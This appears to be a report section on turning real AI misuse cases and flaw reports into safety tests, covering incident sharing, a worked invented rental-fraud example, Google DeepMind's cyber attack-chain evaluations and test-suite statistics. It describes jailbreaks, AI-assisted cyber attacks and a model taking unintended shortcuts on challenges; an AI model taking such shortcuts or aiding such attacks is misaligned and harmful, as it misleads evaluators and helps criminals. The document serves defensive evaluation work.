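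Public incident databases are better at showing how harm happens. The AI Incident Database collects cases from the news, while the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes submissions from users. A test designer can use them to learn who was harmed and in what circumstances, and may find a kind of misuse that nobody has tested for. However, a newspaper article rarely includes the conversation with the model, so the designer usually has to guess what help the model gave. Journalists also prefer unusual stories, so the cases aren't typical.

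### Information sharing and incident reporting

Developers have far more detail than the databases do, and they can pass it to each other or to a government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, distinguishes two ways of doing this. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, usually voluntary and intended to prevent future harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a set definition, generally because a law or agreement requires it. A later section covers those duties.

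The difference matters to test designers because many useful cases would never qualify as incidents. For example, a developer might ban an account after its user has got most of the way to a working attack. Nobody has been harmed, so there may be nothing to report, but testers have a strong reason to check whether the next model would have helped the user complete the attack. The Forum recommends voluntary channels for reporting such near misses.

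It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would have to do this reporting, so they have an interest in keeping such duties narrow. The warning is still plausible, because a company's lawyers would probably hold back a doubtful case if sharing it with a rival meant having to report it to a regulator too.

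### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the Forum's member firms signed an agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting its training data.
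- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who might try and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with chemical or biological weapons or with cyber attacks.

Our researcher's jailbreak would fit the first category. Misuse cases can be harder to classify. If a spy agency used a model to break into networks, a developer could probably describe that as a capability of concern. The Cambodian romance scam in OpenAI's records is much harder to classify, because the scammers mostly used the model for translation and office work, and it showed no dangerous ability.

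The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope keeps the exchange useful and brings together teams that work on the same problems. That is a good argument for biological weapons, where a few specialists need precise details. But the narrow scope leaves many everyday crimes outside the agreement, so developers would have to learn about them from each other's public reports or by some other route. The Forum has helped with this too, by arranging briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and by making sure the right researchers at other firms knew about them.

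Recipients may use what they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, developing models more safely, planning responses to incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and looking for weaknesses in their own systems. Testing includes automated tests and red-teaming, as long as the aim is to find and reduce safety or security risks. A company may therefore build a test from a case it receives from a rival, but may not use the case to improve its product in general.

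Two of the permitted uses can conflict. Safer development includes generating training examples to close known safety gaps. If a developer trains a model on shared jailbreaks and then tests it on the same ones, a good score may only mean that the model has learned to resist those particular jailbreaks. The developer should keep some of them out of training and reserve them for testing.

### What the members have exchanged

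The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, states that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also says the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, and datasets for testing how models respond to them. These datasets are the clearest public sign that private sharing leads to new tests.

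The May document adds that the shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". All of this is the Forum's own account, which does not state how many cases the six companies exchanged. Neither update identifies a test that a member changed because of another member's case, or a problem that such a test caught.

There is a little outside evidence that members use the channel. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI confirmed sharing information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which another company trains its own model to copy a more advanced one. But copying costs the developers money, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate against it. They have less to gain from telling a rival about a criminal who has already left their service, and OpenAI's confirmation does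 not cover such cases.

In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other developers of advanced models. It was still working on this in May. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

This leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. Some of the missing companies release open-weight models and have few usage records of their own, so they would gain the most from other companies' cases. But a member would take a bigger risk by sending details of a dangerous capability to a company it has no agreement with.

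### American government schemes

Gold Eagle is the closest thing the US government has to an information-sharing centre for AI. The White House launched it in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). AI companies, banks and utilities use it to coordinate their work on software flaws found by AI models, so that they don't all search for the same ones.

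Gold Eagle covers software flaws, not misuse of models. A bank might learn from it that its payment system has a flaw, without learning whether criminals had used a chatbot to look for one. Once companies have repaired the flaws, testers could perhaps turn them into realistic cyber tasks, though that isn't the scheme's purpose. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, the same platform that receives reports from FLARE-AI, so CERT/CC may end up handling flaws in AI systems as well as flaws that AI finds in other software.

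A bill in Congress comes closer to what test designers need. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which three members introduced in June, would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme. Under a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the programme would include a national database of AI flaws. The revised text defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues and lists misuse among the terms NIST should consider defining. NIST would have up to three years after the bill became law to report to Congress on the programme's progress, so the programme would not help testers soon.

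Victims could also supply missing information. A US task force on AI met on 12 November 2026 and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A bank knows whether an attack on it succeeded, but it may not know whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

### Why companies hold back

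Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing reports, because regulators are suspicious of rivals who meet to exchange information. A report of a jailbreak reveals little about a company's prices or plans, but a report of a new dangerous capability could reveal a lot, such as how strong an unreleased model is. The Forum limits what members may share and what they may do with it, and it says that its legal and technical arrangements comply with antitrust law. These limits seem adequate for jailbreaks but less reassuring for capabilities, because testers may need the same information that competitors most want.

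Liability is a bigger worry for misuse cases. A report that a model helped a criminal is also evidence that the company knew, which a victim's lawyer could use in court. The Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear lawsuits or penalties. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they exchange information about cyber threats, but EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that it was close to expiring. Even if Congress renews it, a law about cyber threats would do little to protect a company that wants to warn a rival about someone planning to make a poison.

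Outside researchers also face legal risks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists three main obstacles to reporting: the lack of a reporting culture, too few channels, and the lack of legal protection for these researchers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that developers accept anonymous reports and promise not to take legal action. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who sends one report to five companies needs a promise from each. A form that makes it easy to send reports widely can therefore also increase her legal risk.

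Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A developer that explains how it found a case of misuse may reveal how its classifiers work. But a test-builder only needs to know what the user did and how confident the investigators are, so the developer can usually leave out the secret details.

Dangerous details are a much harder problem, because a tester needs them to reproduce a misuse case, but a thief could use them to repeat it. A developer might reasonably send only a vague description of a case involving a pathogen, and the recipient would then have to guess what the model had contributed. One solution is to write two versions, a summary for many recipients and a full account for a few named people at each company. The Forum's exchange could carry the full account, since it already handles material that is too sensitive to publish. A later section discusses another option, which is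 to send a finished test instead of the case behind it.

### What a report must contain

A report needs at least seven things before another developer can build a good test from it. The last column of the table shows how the FLARE-AI form handles each. The form covers more kinds of information than any of the 12 systems its authors compared.

| What the report must contain | Why a tester needs it | On the FLARE-AI form |
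|---|---|---|
| The model, its version, its tools and how the person reached it | To recreate the conditions | System required; further detail varies |
| The person's aim, apparent skill and resources | To decide which attacker the test represents | Some questions, if malicious use is plausible |
| The requests and replies, or a close description of each step | To write a task that calls for the same help | Optional |
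| What the model produced and whether it worked | To decide what counts as success | No separate required field; may appear in the description |
| The number of attempts and successes | To decide how many times to run the test | Optional |
| What the reporter saw, and what they only inferred | To avoid testing for a harm that never happened | Optional evidence files |
| The date, whether the flaw is already public, and who may see and use the report | To handle it safely and within its terms | Date required; public status optional |

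The steps for reproducing the flaw are optional, so someone could complete every required field without telling a tester how to reproduce it. Leaving them optional is understandable in a form that aims to attract more reports. If the reporter gives a session identifier, staff at the company that hosts the model can look up the original conversation and recover some of the missing detail. Other developers can't do that, so a report that goes to several companies needs to include the steps.

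If a report leaves out the number of attempts, the recipient may not believe it. Suppose our researcher's wording works on one company's model only once in every 50 tries, but she doesn't mention this. A second company, whose model has the same weakness, tries the wording 20 times. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the company will probably conclude that its model is safe. If it knew the rate, it could use the rule of three and make about 150 attempts, which would give it a 95% chance of at least one success.

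Volunteers can produce statistics about a model's flaws. Longpre and colleagues describe a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in which participants had to write statistically valid reports of flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes.

Flaw reports and misuse cases tend to lack different information. A researcher who reports a flaw can supply the exact prompt and its success rate, but can only guess who would use it. A developer that bans a criminal may know a lot about the person, but will often remove the conversation before sharing the case, to protect privacy. A developer that receives a flaw report can sometimes get both kinds of information by searching its own records for people who have already tried the same prompt. If it finds any who used the replies to cause or prepare harm, it has a misuse case and the prompt needed to build a test.

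## Turning a misuse case into a test

To turn a misuse case into a test, testers have to find out which ability the model supplied and write a task that requires it, so that the result shows whether the next model could give other people the same help. Replaying the criminal's requests, as OpenAI did with GAO's, is quicker, but it produces a test that is too easy to pass.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to update their threat scenarios using incident reports and threat intelligence, and to consider linking each scenario to specific tests. A test-builder can get from a report to a test in nine steps, illustrated below with an invented fraud case.

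Three people advertise holiday flats that don't exist and ask for deposits. They connect a model to their email account and tell it to answer enquiries in five languages, keep track of what it has told each person, and list those who seem ready to pay. The model's developer eventually finds and bans the account. Usage records show the gang handled 400 conversations a week, and one member writes that they used to manage about 60.

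### Finding what the tests missed

The first step is to check whether existing tests already cover the case. Suppose the suite includes a test of how convincingly a model writes a phishing email and another of whether it refuses to write a fake advert. A model could write unconvincing phishing emails, refuse to write the advert, and still run the gang's inbox, because neither test requires it to keep track of hundreds of conversations. Someone searching the suite by topic might miss this gap, since both tests are about fraud. The builder should ask whether a model could look safe on every existing test and still have given this help. If it couldn't, adding the case as another version of the nearest test is enough.

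The second step is to identify the ability the model supplied. The builder lists the stages of the fraud, who did each one, and how the gang would have managed without the model.

| Stage | Who did it | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the flats and writing the adverts | The gang | No change |
| Translating messages | The model | Free translation tools, a little slower |
| Answering 400 people a week without contradicting earlier messages | The model | About 60 people a week, by the gang's own account |
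| Picking out who is ready to pay | The model, with the gang checking | By hand, more slowly |
| Receiving and moving the money | The gang | No change |

The model did the translation, but a translation test would be of little use because free tools translate almost as well. The best ability to test is keeping hundreds of conversations consistent. The figure of 60 comes from a criminal who may be exaggerating, so the test builder should measure it later.

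The third step is to separate the model's contribution from the person's, which is harder because both may have contributed to the same stage. The gang might have spent weeks refining the instructions that made the model reliable. The builder can run the task on the misused model with instructions as good as the gang's, then with a plain request. Suppose it succeeds 70% of the time with the careful instructions and 20% with the plain ones. If the next model scores 75% and 65%, its best performance has barely improved, but people without the gang's skill can now get most of the benefit, which a test using only the careful instructions would not show.

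### Rebuilding the case safely

Next, the builder recreates the situation in a sealed environment. For the flat fraud, this environment could contain a mail server with no internet connection, invented flats, and 400 fictional enquirers whose messages another model writes from short profiles. Some enquirers change their dates, and others switch languages halfway through. The builder also gives the model everything the gang gave it, including the adverts, because making the model write its own adverts would test a different ability.

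Simulated victims may be more gullible or more suspicious than real ones. That matters little here, because the test measures how consistently the model answers people and doesn't depend on whether they would pay. If the model's main contribution had been persuasion, the test would probably need human participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such a test with 610 volunteers. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared how far the two groups' opinions moved and how willing people were to donate money or sign a petition. This kind of test costs much more than a simulated inbox, and it has to use topics on which changing someone's mind does no harm.

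The fifth step is to remove personal and hazardous detail. Changing the victims' names is not enough, because a distinctive story can still identify someone. An investigator who has permission to read the original conversations can write a summary of what happened at each stage for the builder to work from.

For a capability test, the builder can remove the fraud and have the model answer enquiries for an honest letting agency. The work requires the same ability, the model has no reason to refuse, and a criminal who got hold of the test would learn very little. But cleaning up a case can change how hard it is, so the builder should run both versions on the misused model with its refusals removed. If the model does well on the original and badly on the clean version, the cleaning removed something important. Cleaning up a case is much harder when it involves a pathogen, because the dangerous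 detail may be what the model supplied, and a harmless substitute may test only a related skill.

The builder then writes variants, so that the test measures a general ability. The flats might become second-hand cars, and the number of conversations might range from 50 to several thousand. New variants usually provide more information than repeated runs of the same one, because a model that succeeds once on a variant will often succeed on it again. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that a set of runs is worth:

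effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per variant, and ρ measures how strongly runs of the same variant tend to agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If ρ is 0.5, ten variants with ten runs each are equivalent to 100 / 5.5, or about 18 independent runs. Fifty variants with two runs each are equivalent to 100 / 1.5, or about 67. Both designs use about the same amount of computing, but the second requires someone to write 40 more variants.

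### Baseline, scoring and the choice of test

The seventh step is to set a baseline, and the flat fraud needs two. The first is what three people can do in a week with free translation tools and a spreadsheet. The second is the score of the misused model, which the developer knows was good enough to help a real gang. Suppose three people keep 80 conversations going and the misused model manages 400. That would mean the model multiplied the gang's capacity by five, which is substantial but less than the nearly sevenfold increase the gang claimed. If the next model manages 2,000, it would make the same fraud much easier to expand.

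The eighth step is to check the scoring. The builder can fix certain facts, such as each flat's price and free dates, and have a program check every reply against them. The score has to count unanswered messages as failures, because otherwise a model could avoid contradicting itself by never replying. Before relying on the program, the builder should test whether it can tell a good set of replies written by a person from a deliberately bad set.

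Someone also has to check the records of the runs for unintended shortcuts. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had taken them on two of the 11 hard cyber challenges it solved. The company's experts read the records, judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and kept them in the total. That was reasonable for a safety test, because leaving them out could have understated the model's ability.

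The last step is to decide whether the case belongs among the capability tests, the safeguard tests or both. The flat fraud belongs in both, because the honest letting agency becomes a capability test and the fraudulent version, with all protections switched on, becomes a safeguard test. Each message looks like ordinary business on its own, so the safeguard test has to run through a full week of messages and record whether and when the developer's monitoring flags the account. The builder should also include some honest agencies, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everyone would get a perfect score.

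According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber tests before they add safety measures, again afterwards, and once more close to release. The capability test belongs in the first round and the safeguard test in the second. Running both in the third would catch late changes to the model.

Even a good fraud test may not affect the release decision. The Frontier Model Forum lists its six members' cyber thresholds, and only Meta's mention large-scale fraud and scams. At the other five companies, a model could do worryingly well at running the gang's inbox without crossing a cyber threshold. Staff could still use the result to argue for better monitoring.

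### Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework

Google DeepMind has published the fullest example of designing tests from observed misuse. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued these attempts from more than 20 countries.

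The researchers used this catalogue, along with a large dataset of cyber incidents, to choose seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, the database trick in the web shop example at the start
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about
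- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

They gave priority to attacks that seemed both likely and very harmful.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers next selected 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and the WannaCry ransomware, and split each into the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take if a Google cyber expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

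| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization (preparing malware and other tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing the data) | 18% | 5 |

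These shares show where help from AI would save an attacker the most. If stage i takes a share sᵢ of the cost, and AI reduces the cost of that stage by a fraction rᵢ, the cost of the whole attack falls by:

saving = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₇r₇

Based on the average figures, a model that halves the cost of weaponization makes the attack about 18% cheaper, while one that halves the cost of installation makes it less than 2% cheaper. Test-builders would therefore learn more from measuring how much a model helps with weaponization.

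The estimates are rough. Only one or two experts initially estimated each attack, and a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average cost of the last stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The experts also assumed a skilled attacker. A novice who can't write malware would gain far more from help with weaponization than a percentage saving suggests, because it would make an impossible attack possible. Developers whose thresholds concern low-skilled attackers would need separate estimates for novices.

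To test the bottleneck skills, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges from a private library owned by the company Pattern Labs. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed 30 commands per challenge, solved 11: both of the simplest ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 12, with no hard ones.) The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers a breakthrough. The model is long out of date, so that conclusion is now only of historical interest.

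Their finding about neglected skills has held up better. They argued that cyber tests had concentrated on exploiting software flaws and paid too little attention to how attackers avoid detection and keep their access. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden and about 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws, so a suite limited to exploitation would have missed much of what the model could do. These results don't prove that it was better at hiding, since the two groups of challenges may not have been equally difficult.

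The framework has two gaps. The first is that its results don't show how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. The researchers proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation, and updating the basket as attacks changed. They charted the stages where AI might reduce costs, but they reported the model's results as success rates, not savings. To turn these results into a cost, they would need to know how much of a real attacker's work each solved challenge replaces.

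The second gap is that the tests are only loosely linked to the misuse. The 12,000 attempts helped determine which types of attack to study, but the bottlenecks came from older attacks by people, and the challenges came from an existing library. This approach works well for covering a field broadly, but it may miss an unusual detail of a single case, such as a gang using a model to manage its inbox.

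### What Google has done since

By November 2025 the original challenges were becoming too easy. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one, but that comparison is less fair because Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and had up to 200 attempts per challenge.

Google had expected this and commissioned a harder set from the same outside company. The 50 original challenges mostly tested individual skills, while the 13 new ones simulate complete, multi-stage attacks and cover all seven attack types. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of the new ones. Google therefore decided that the model had passed its alert threshold, which warns that a dangerous level may be close, but had not reached that level.

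Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (February 2026) reports the same verdict on a model with greater cyber ability, but not how many challenges the model solved. Once the testers took running costs into account, the model did considerably worse in its slower "Deep Think" mode than in its normal one. This comparison is closer to the cost-based measure that Google's researchers had proposed, although the card doesn't report any savings for an attacker.

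Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is far longer, at 217 pages. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds, and complains that many of the scores came with no way to interpret them. Baselines showing what an attacker could have done without the model would help readers more than extra pages.

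### Weighting cases by frequency or severity

A developer with hundreds of misuse cases can't take all of them through nine steps, so it has to choose which to turn into tests first. Starting with the most common cases can give a poor result.

In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, 560 used the model to develop malware and 54 used it for lateral movement. A test weighted by frequency would therefore count malware about ten times as much as lateral movement, although lateral movement was the better sign of a high-risk account.

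Multiplying each count by the average risk score barely helps. If the malware accounts scored about the same as the average for all accounts (46.8, against 56.4 for lateral movement), the ratio of malware to lateral movement falls only from 10.4 to 8.6. A ten-point difference in score could also represent a small difference in harm or an enormous one.

A better weight would estimate the harm that the model adds:

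weight = number of users × increase in the chance of success × harm if the attack succeeds

Suppose the model raises a malware writer's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and a successful attack does $50,000 of damage. Each account then adds $1,000 of expected harm, and all 560 add $560,000. Suppose it also raises the chance of success for someone moving laterally inside a network by 5 points, and success there does $400,000 of damage. Each of those accounts adds $20,000, and all 54 add $1,080,000. Lateral movement now ranks first, with about twice the expected harm of malware writing.

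The figures for chance and damage are invented, and a real developer would also have to guess them. If the true harm per lateral movement account were a quarter of the estimate, malware would come first again. This dependence on guesses is the best argument for weighting by frequency, since developers can count accounts but can rarely observe harm. Common crimes can also do more damage in total than rare ones. But weighting by frequency also relies on a guess about harm, because it treats every case as equally harmful, which is clearly wrong.

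A developer could handle this uncertainty by making one list of the most common activities and another of the most harmful, then converting cases from the top of both into tests. An activity that ranks high on both lists should come first. The developer should also try a range of plausible harm estimates and check whether the order changes.

### Measuring coverage

The same weights can show how much of the observed misuse a test suite covers. Let wᵢ be the weight of technique i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the suite has a test for it and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

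coverage = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

This measure is the weighted share of observed techniques that have a test. A small example can be built from Guru and colleagues' figures for five activities. Besides the malware and lateral movement accounts, about 538 accounts disguised files or code, 465 collected data from a machine, and 457 disabled its defences. In the example, one suite tests all of these activities except lateral movement, and a smaller suite tests only malware development and lateral movement.

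| Weighting | Coverage without a lateral movement test | Coverage with only malware and lateral movement tests |
|---|---|---|
| All activities equal | 80% | 40% |
| Number of accounts | 97% | 30% |
| Accounts × risk score (average score assumed for the four common activities) | 97% | 30% |
| Accounts × harm, with lateral movement 20 times as harmful per account | 65% | 53% |

When coverage is weighted by frequency, the suite without a lateral movement test looks almost complete, although it leaves out the activity most typical of high-risk users. With the harm weights, it leaves out about a third of the total. If a lateral movement account did more than about 27 times as much harm as the others, the smaller suite would have the higher coverage. Readers therefore learn little from a coverage percentage unless the developer also publishes the weights.

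Coverage is useful for spotting gaps, but it's a bad target because a weak test counts as much as a good one. A developer could raise the figure quickly by adding easy questions. To avoid this, the developer could set tᵢ to 1 only after a model known to have helped with that technique has scored high on the test. The formula also leaves out techniques that nobody has observed, so a suite with 100% coverage could still miss most of the danger from a stronger model.

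### Why whole attacks need their own tests

Even a suite with a good test for every technique can miss the ability to combine them. The espionage campaign that received Anthropic's maximum risk score used only 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues explain that its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available hacking tools. The model could then run commands, look at the results and choose what to do next. A suite with one test for each of the 30 techniques would be the same for a much less dangerous user who used the same techniques.

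Testing each technique separately leaves out the work of linking them together. The tester chooses the next step, gives the model the information it needs and starts it afresh on each task, even if it failed the previous one. In a real attack, the model has to choose the steps, find the information and recover from its mistakes.

Two models can get identical scores when techniques are tested separately but differ widely in how often they complete an attack. Suppose each model succeeds on 90% of attempts at each of ten techniques, and an attack needs all ten in a row. The first model never notices when a step has failed. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The second model notices each failure and retries once, which raises its chance of completing each step to 99% and the whole attack to 0.99^10, or about 90%.

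A model may also be able to complete an attack without a skill that the test's builder thought necessary. For example, it might fail a password-cracking test but, when attacking a whole network, find the password in an old file.

High scores on separate skills can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of Google's hard single-skill challenges but none of Google's 13 complete attacks. A developer that ran only the single-skill challenges might have concluded that the model could carry out serious attacks. Scores for each stage of an attack would show how close the model came to completing it.

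Complete attacks take a lot of work to build. It takes less work to test pairs of techniques, where the model has to use the result of the first in the second. The 482 techniques in Anthropic's data form 231,842 ordered pairs (482 × 481), which is too many to test, but misuse cases can narrow the choice because a good case description records which technique followed which. The builder could test the most important pairs on every model and use the complete attacks only on models that do well.

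The flat fraud needs the same approach. Separate tests could show whether a model translates messages, answers questions about a flat and recognises an eager buyer, but not whether it could do all three for 400 people at once while remembering what it had told each of them.

### Evidence that misuse has changed a test

There is some public evidence that observed misuse shapes tests, but documented cases of a particular discovery leading to a particular test are hard to find. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro comes close. In it, Google DeepMind says it used real-world threat intelligence and expert advice to choose a representative set of attacks, then identified the skills they required and built challenges around those skills. Along with the 2025 paper, this is good evidence that knowledge of real attacks influenced the original design of the test suite.

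The second set is weaker evidence of feedback from new cases. Google said it built the set because the first would soon be too easy for its models, and it also improved the tests by extending them to all seven types of attack. The report doesn't attribute any of the new challenges to misuse discovered since the first set.

Anthropic's study of banned accounts led to clearer changes, but these were to its safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that the company updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users and extended its automated detection to behaviour the study had revealed. It was also developing ways to detect AI agents that run several stages of an attack on their own. Anthropic may have tested these changes on known cases before adopting them, but Guru and colleagues don't name any pre-release test that the company added or rewrote.

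Developers have good reason to keep the content of such tests secret, but they could publish a short entry for each new test, giving the month they discovered the misuse, the general kind of ability involved, and whether the misused model scored high on the finished test. An entry for the flat fraud would need only a sentence or two, and it would let outsiders check that the developer had turned the case into a working test.

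## Keeping the test suite valid as cases are added

Adding tests to a suite covers more misuse but makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 40 of the 100 tasks in a suite. The developer then adds 50 harder tasks built from recent misuse cases, and the model solves 5 of them. Its score falls from 40% to 30% (45 of 150), although the model hasn't changed. If a stronger successor scored 36% on the larger suite, it would look weaker than the old model, whose published score was 40%.

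### Comparing scores across versions

The simplest remedy is to give every model the same fixed set of tasks under the same conditions and report those results separately from results on new tasks. The old model then scores 40% on the fixed tasks and 10% on the new ones, and later models can be compared with it on each set. A smaller fixed set would take less work to run but give less precise results. If a model's true success rate is 40%, the typical chance error is about 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 11 with 20.

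Common tasks can also show whether a model has improved more at recent kinds of misuse than at older ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts models' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form:

odds of success = ability of the model / difficulty of the task

The old model's odds of success are 40 to 60, or 2/3, on the common tasks and 5 to 45, or 1/9, on the new ones, so the new tasks are six times as difficult. Suppose a successor solves 60% of the common tasks, or odds of 1.5. Its predicted odds on the new tasks are 1.5 / 6 = 0.25, a success rate of 20%, or 10 tasks out of 50. If it solves 20, it has improved much more at the recent misuse than at the common tasks, and the developer should find out why.

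Jin and colleagues used this method to measure models' hazardous knowledge of chemistry and biology, and found that it rose within every model family over 41 months of releases. They also argue that results from separate tests cannot be made comparable afterwards if the tests used different models, procedures and scales. A developer therefore needs to plan the common tasks before the suite grows. The US standards institute, NIST, applied related statistical models to 22 leading AI models on three popular benchmarks. Its method also estimates each question's difficulty, which helps a test-builder see whether new tasks are harder than old ones.

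On keeping test conditions the same, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to score every model the same way. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and regional members, lets testers vary the prompts and settings if they want each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. A developer that wants both a trend and an upper limit can run the common tasks twice, once with the same prompts and settings for every model and once with those that suit each model best, as with the computing limits described earlier.

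The guidance also recommends three-part version numbers. In a version number such as 2.1.3, the first part changes when the design changes, the second when testers add or adjust tasks, and the third when they fix a bug. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing the version next to the test's name wherever anyone cites a score. Otherwise, a reader could easily mistake the fall from 40% to 30% for a real change.

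### More tests, more false alarms

Suppose a suite has 20 tests, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm about a harmless model through bad luck in the runs. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If each of 50 independent tests has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Real tests overlap, which usually lowers this figure, but a large suite will still raise false alarms often enough for staff to start ignoring them.

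A developer could cut each test's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% by requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. That would reduce the chance of any false alarm across the suite to about 5%, but the suite would also miss more real dangers. It is usually better to use confirmation runs, in which the tester repeats any test that raises an alarm, using fresh attempts. A harmless model has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of triggering the same test twice, so the chance of a confirmed false alarm across the suite is again about 5%.

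Confirmation can also miss real dangers. If a dangerous model triggers the alarm in 80% of rounds, it will trigger two in a row only 64% of the time. The tester can reduce these misses by making more attempts in the confirmation round. If that round catches a dangerous model 95% of the time, the overall detection rate is 76%. The developer should hold back the release until the confirmation is finished.

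Repeating a test guards only against chance results. A broken scoring program will give the same wrong result each time, so the tester should also read the test records and try new variants of the task.

The developer has to set the alarm level and the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise it could repeat a test until the model passed. A model that triggers the alarm in 80% of rounds has a 49% chance of passing at least one round in three (1 − 0.8^3).

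*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed thresholds used by Sangfor, a Chinese security firm that employs some of the researchers. Sangfor sells a small safety classifier, which it calls a guardrail. When an attack gets past the guardrail, the company retrains it and scores the new version from 0 to 100, deducting points for missing attacks and for blocking harmless requests. The company deploys the new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

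This rule retests old threats every time but compares each version only with the one before. The guardrail could lose 4 points on an old threat in each of five rounds, 20 points in total, without breaking the rule. In practice, its score on the oldest threat fell only from 96.65 to 96.24 over five rounds. Also comparing each version's score with the best earlier score would prevent a slow decline.

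### Keeping training cases out of the tests

A developer that finds a new jailbreak will want to train its safeguards on it and also test the next model with it. As with jailbreaks that companies share, the developer needs different examples for each purpose. The test team should therefore divide the jailbreak's variants before any training begins, give some to the training team and keep the rest secret for testing.

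How much a good score shows depends on what the test team withholds. The invented holiday-flat fraud gives three options.

| What the training team doesn't see | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Other wordings | The same fake flats, described differently | The safeguard doesn't depend on exact words |
| Variants of the method | Fake second-hand cars instead of flats | The fix covers the method |
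| A whole family of methods | An investment scam | The fix may help against misuse that nobody has found yet |

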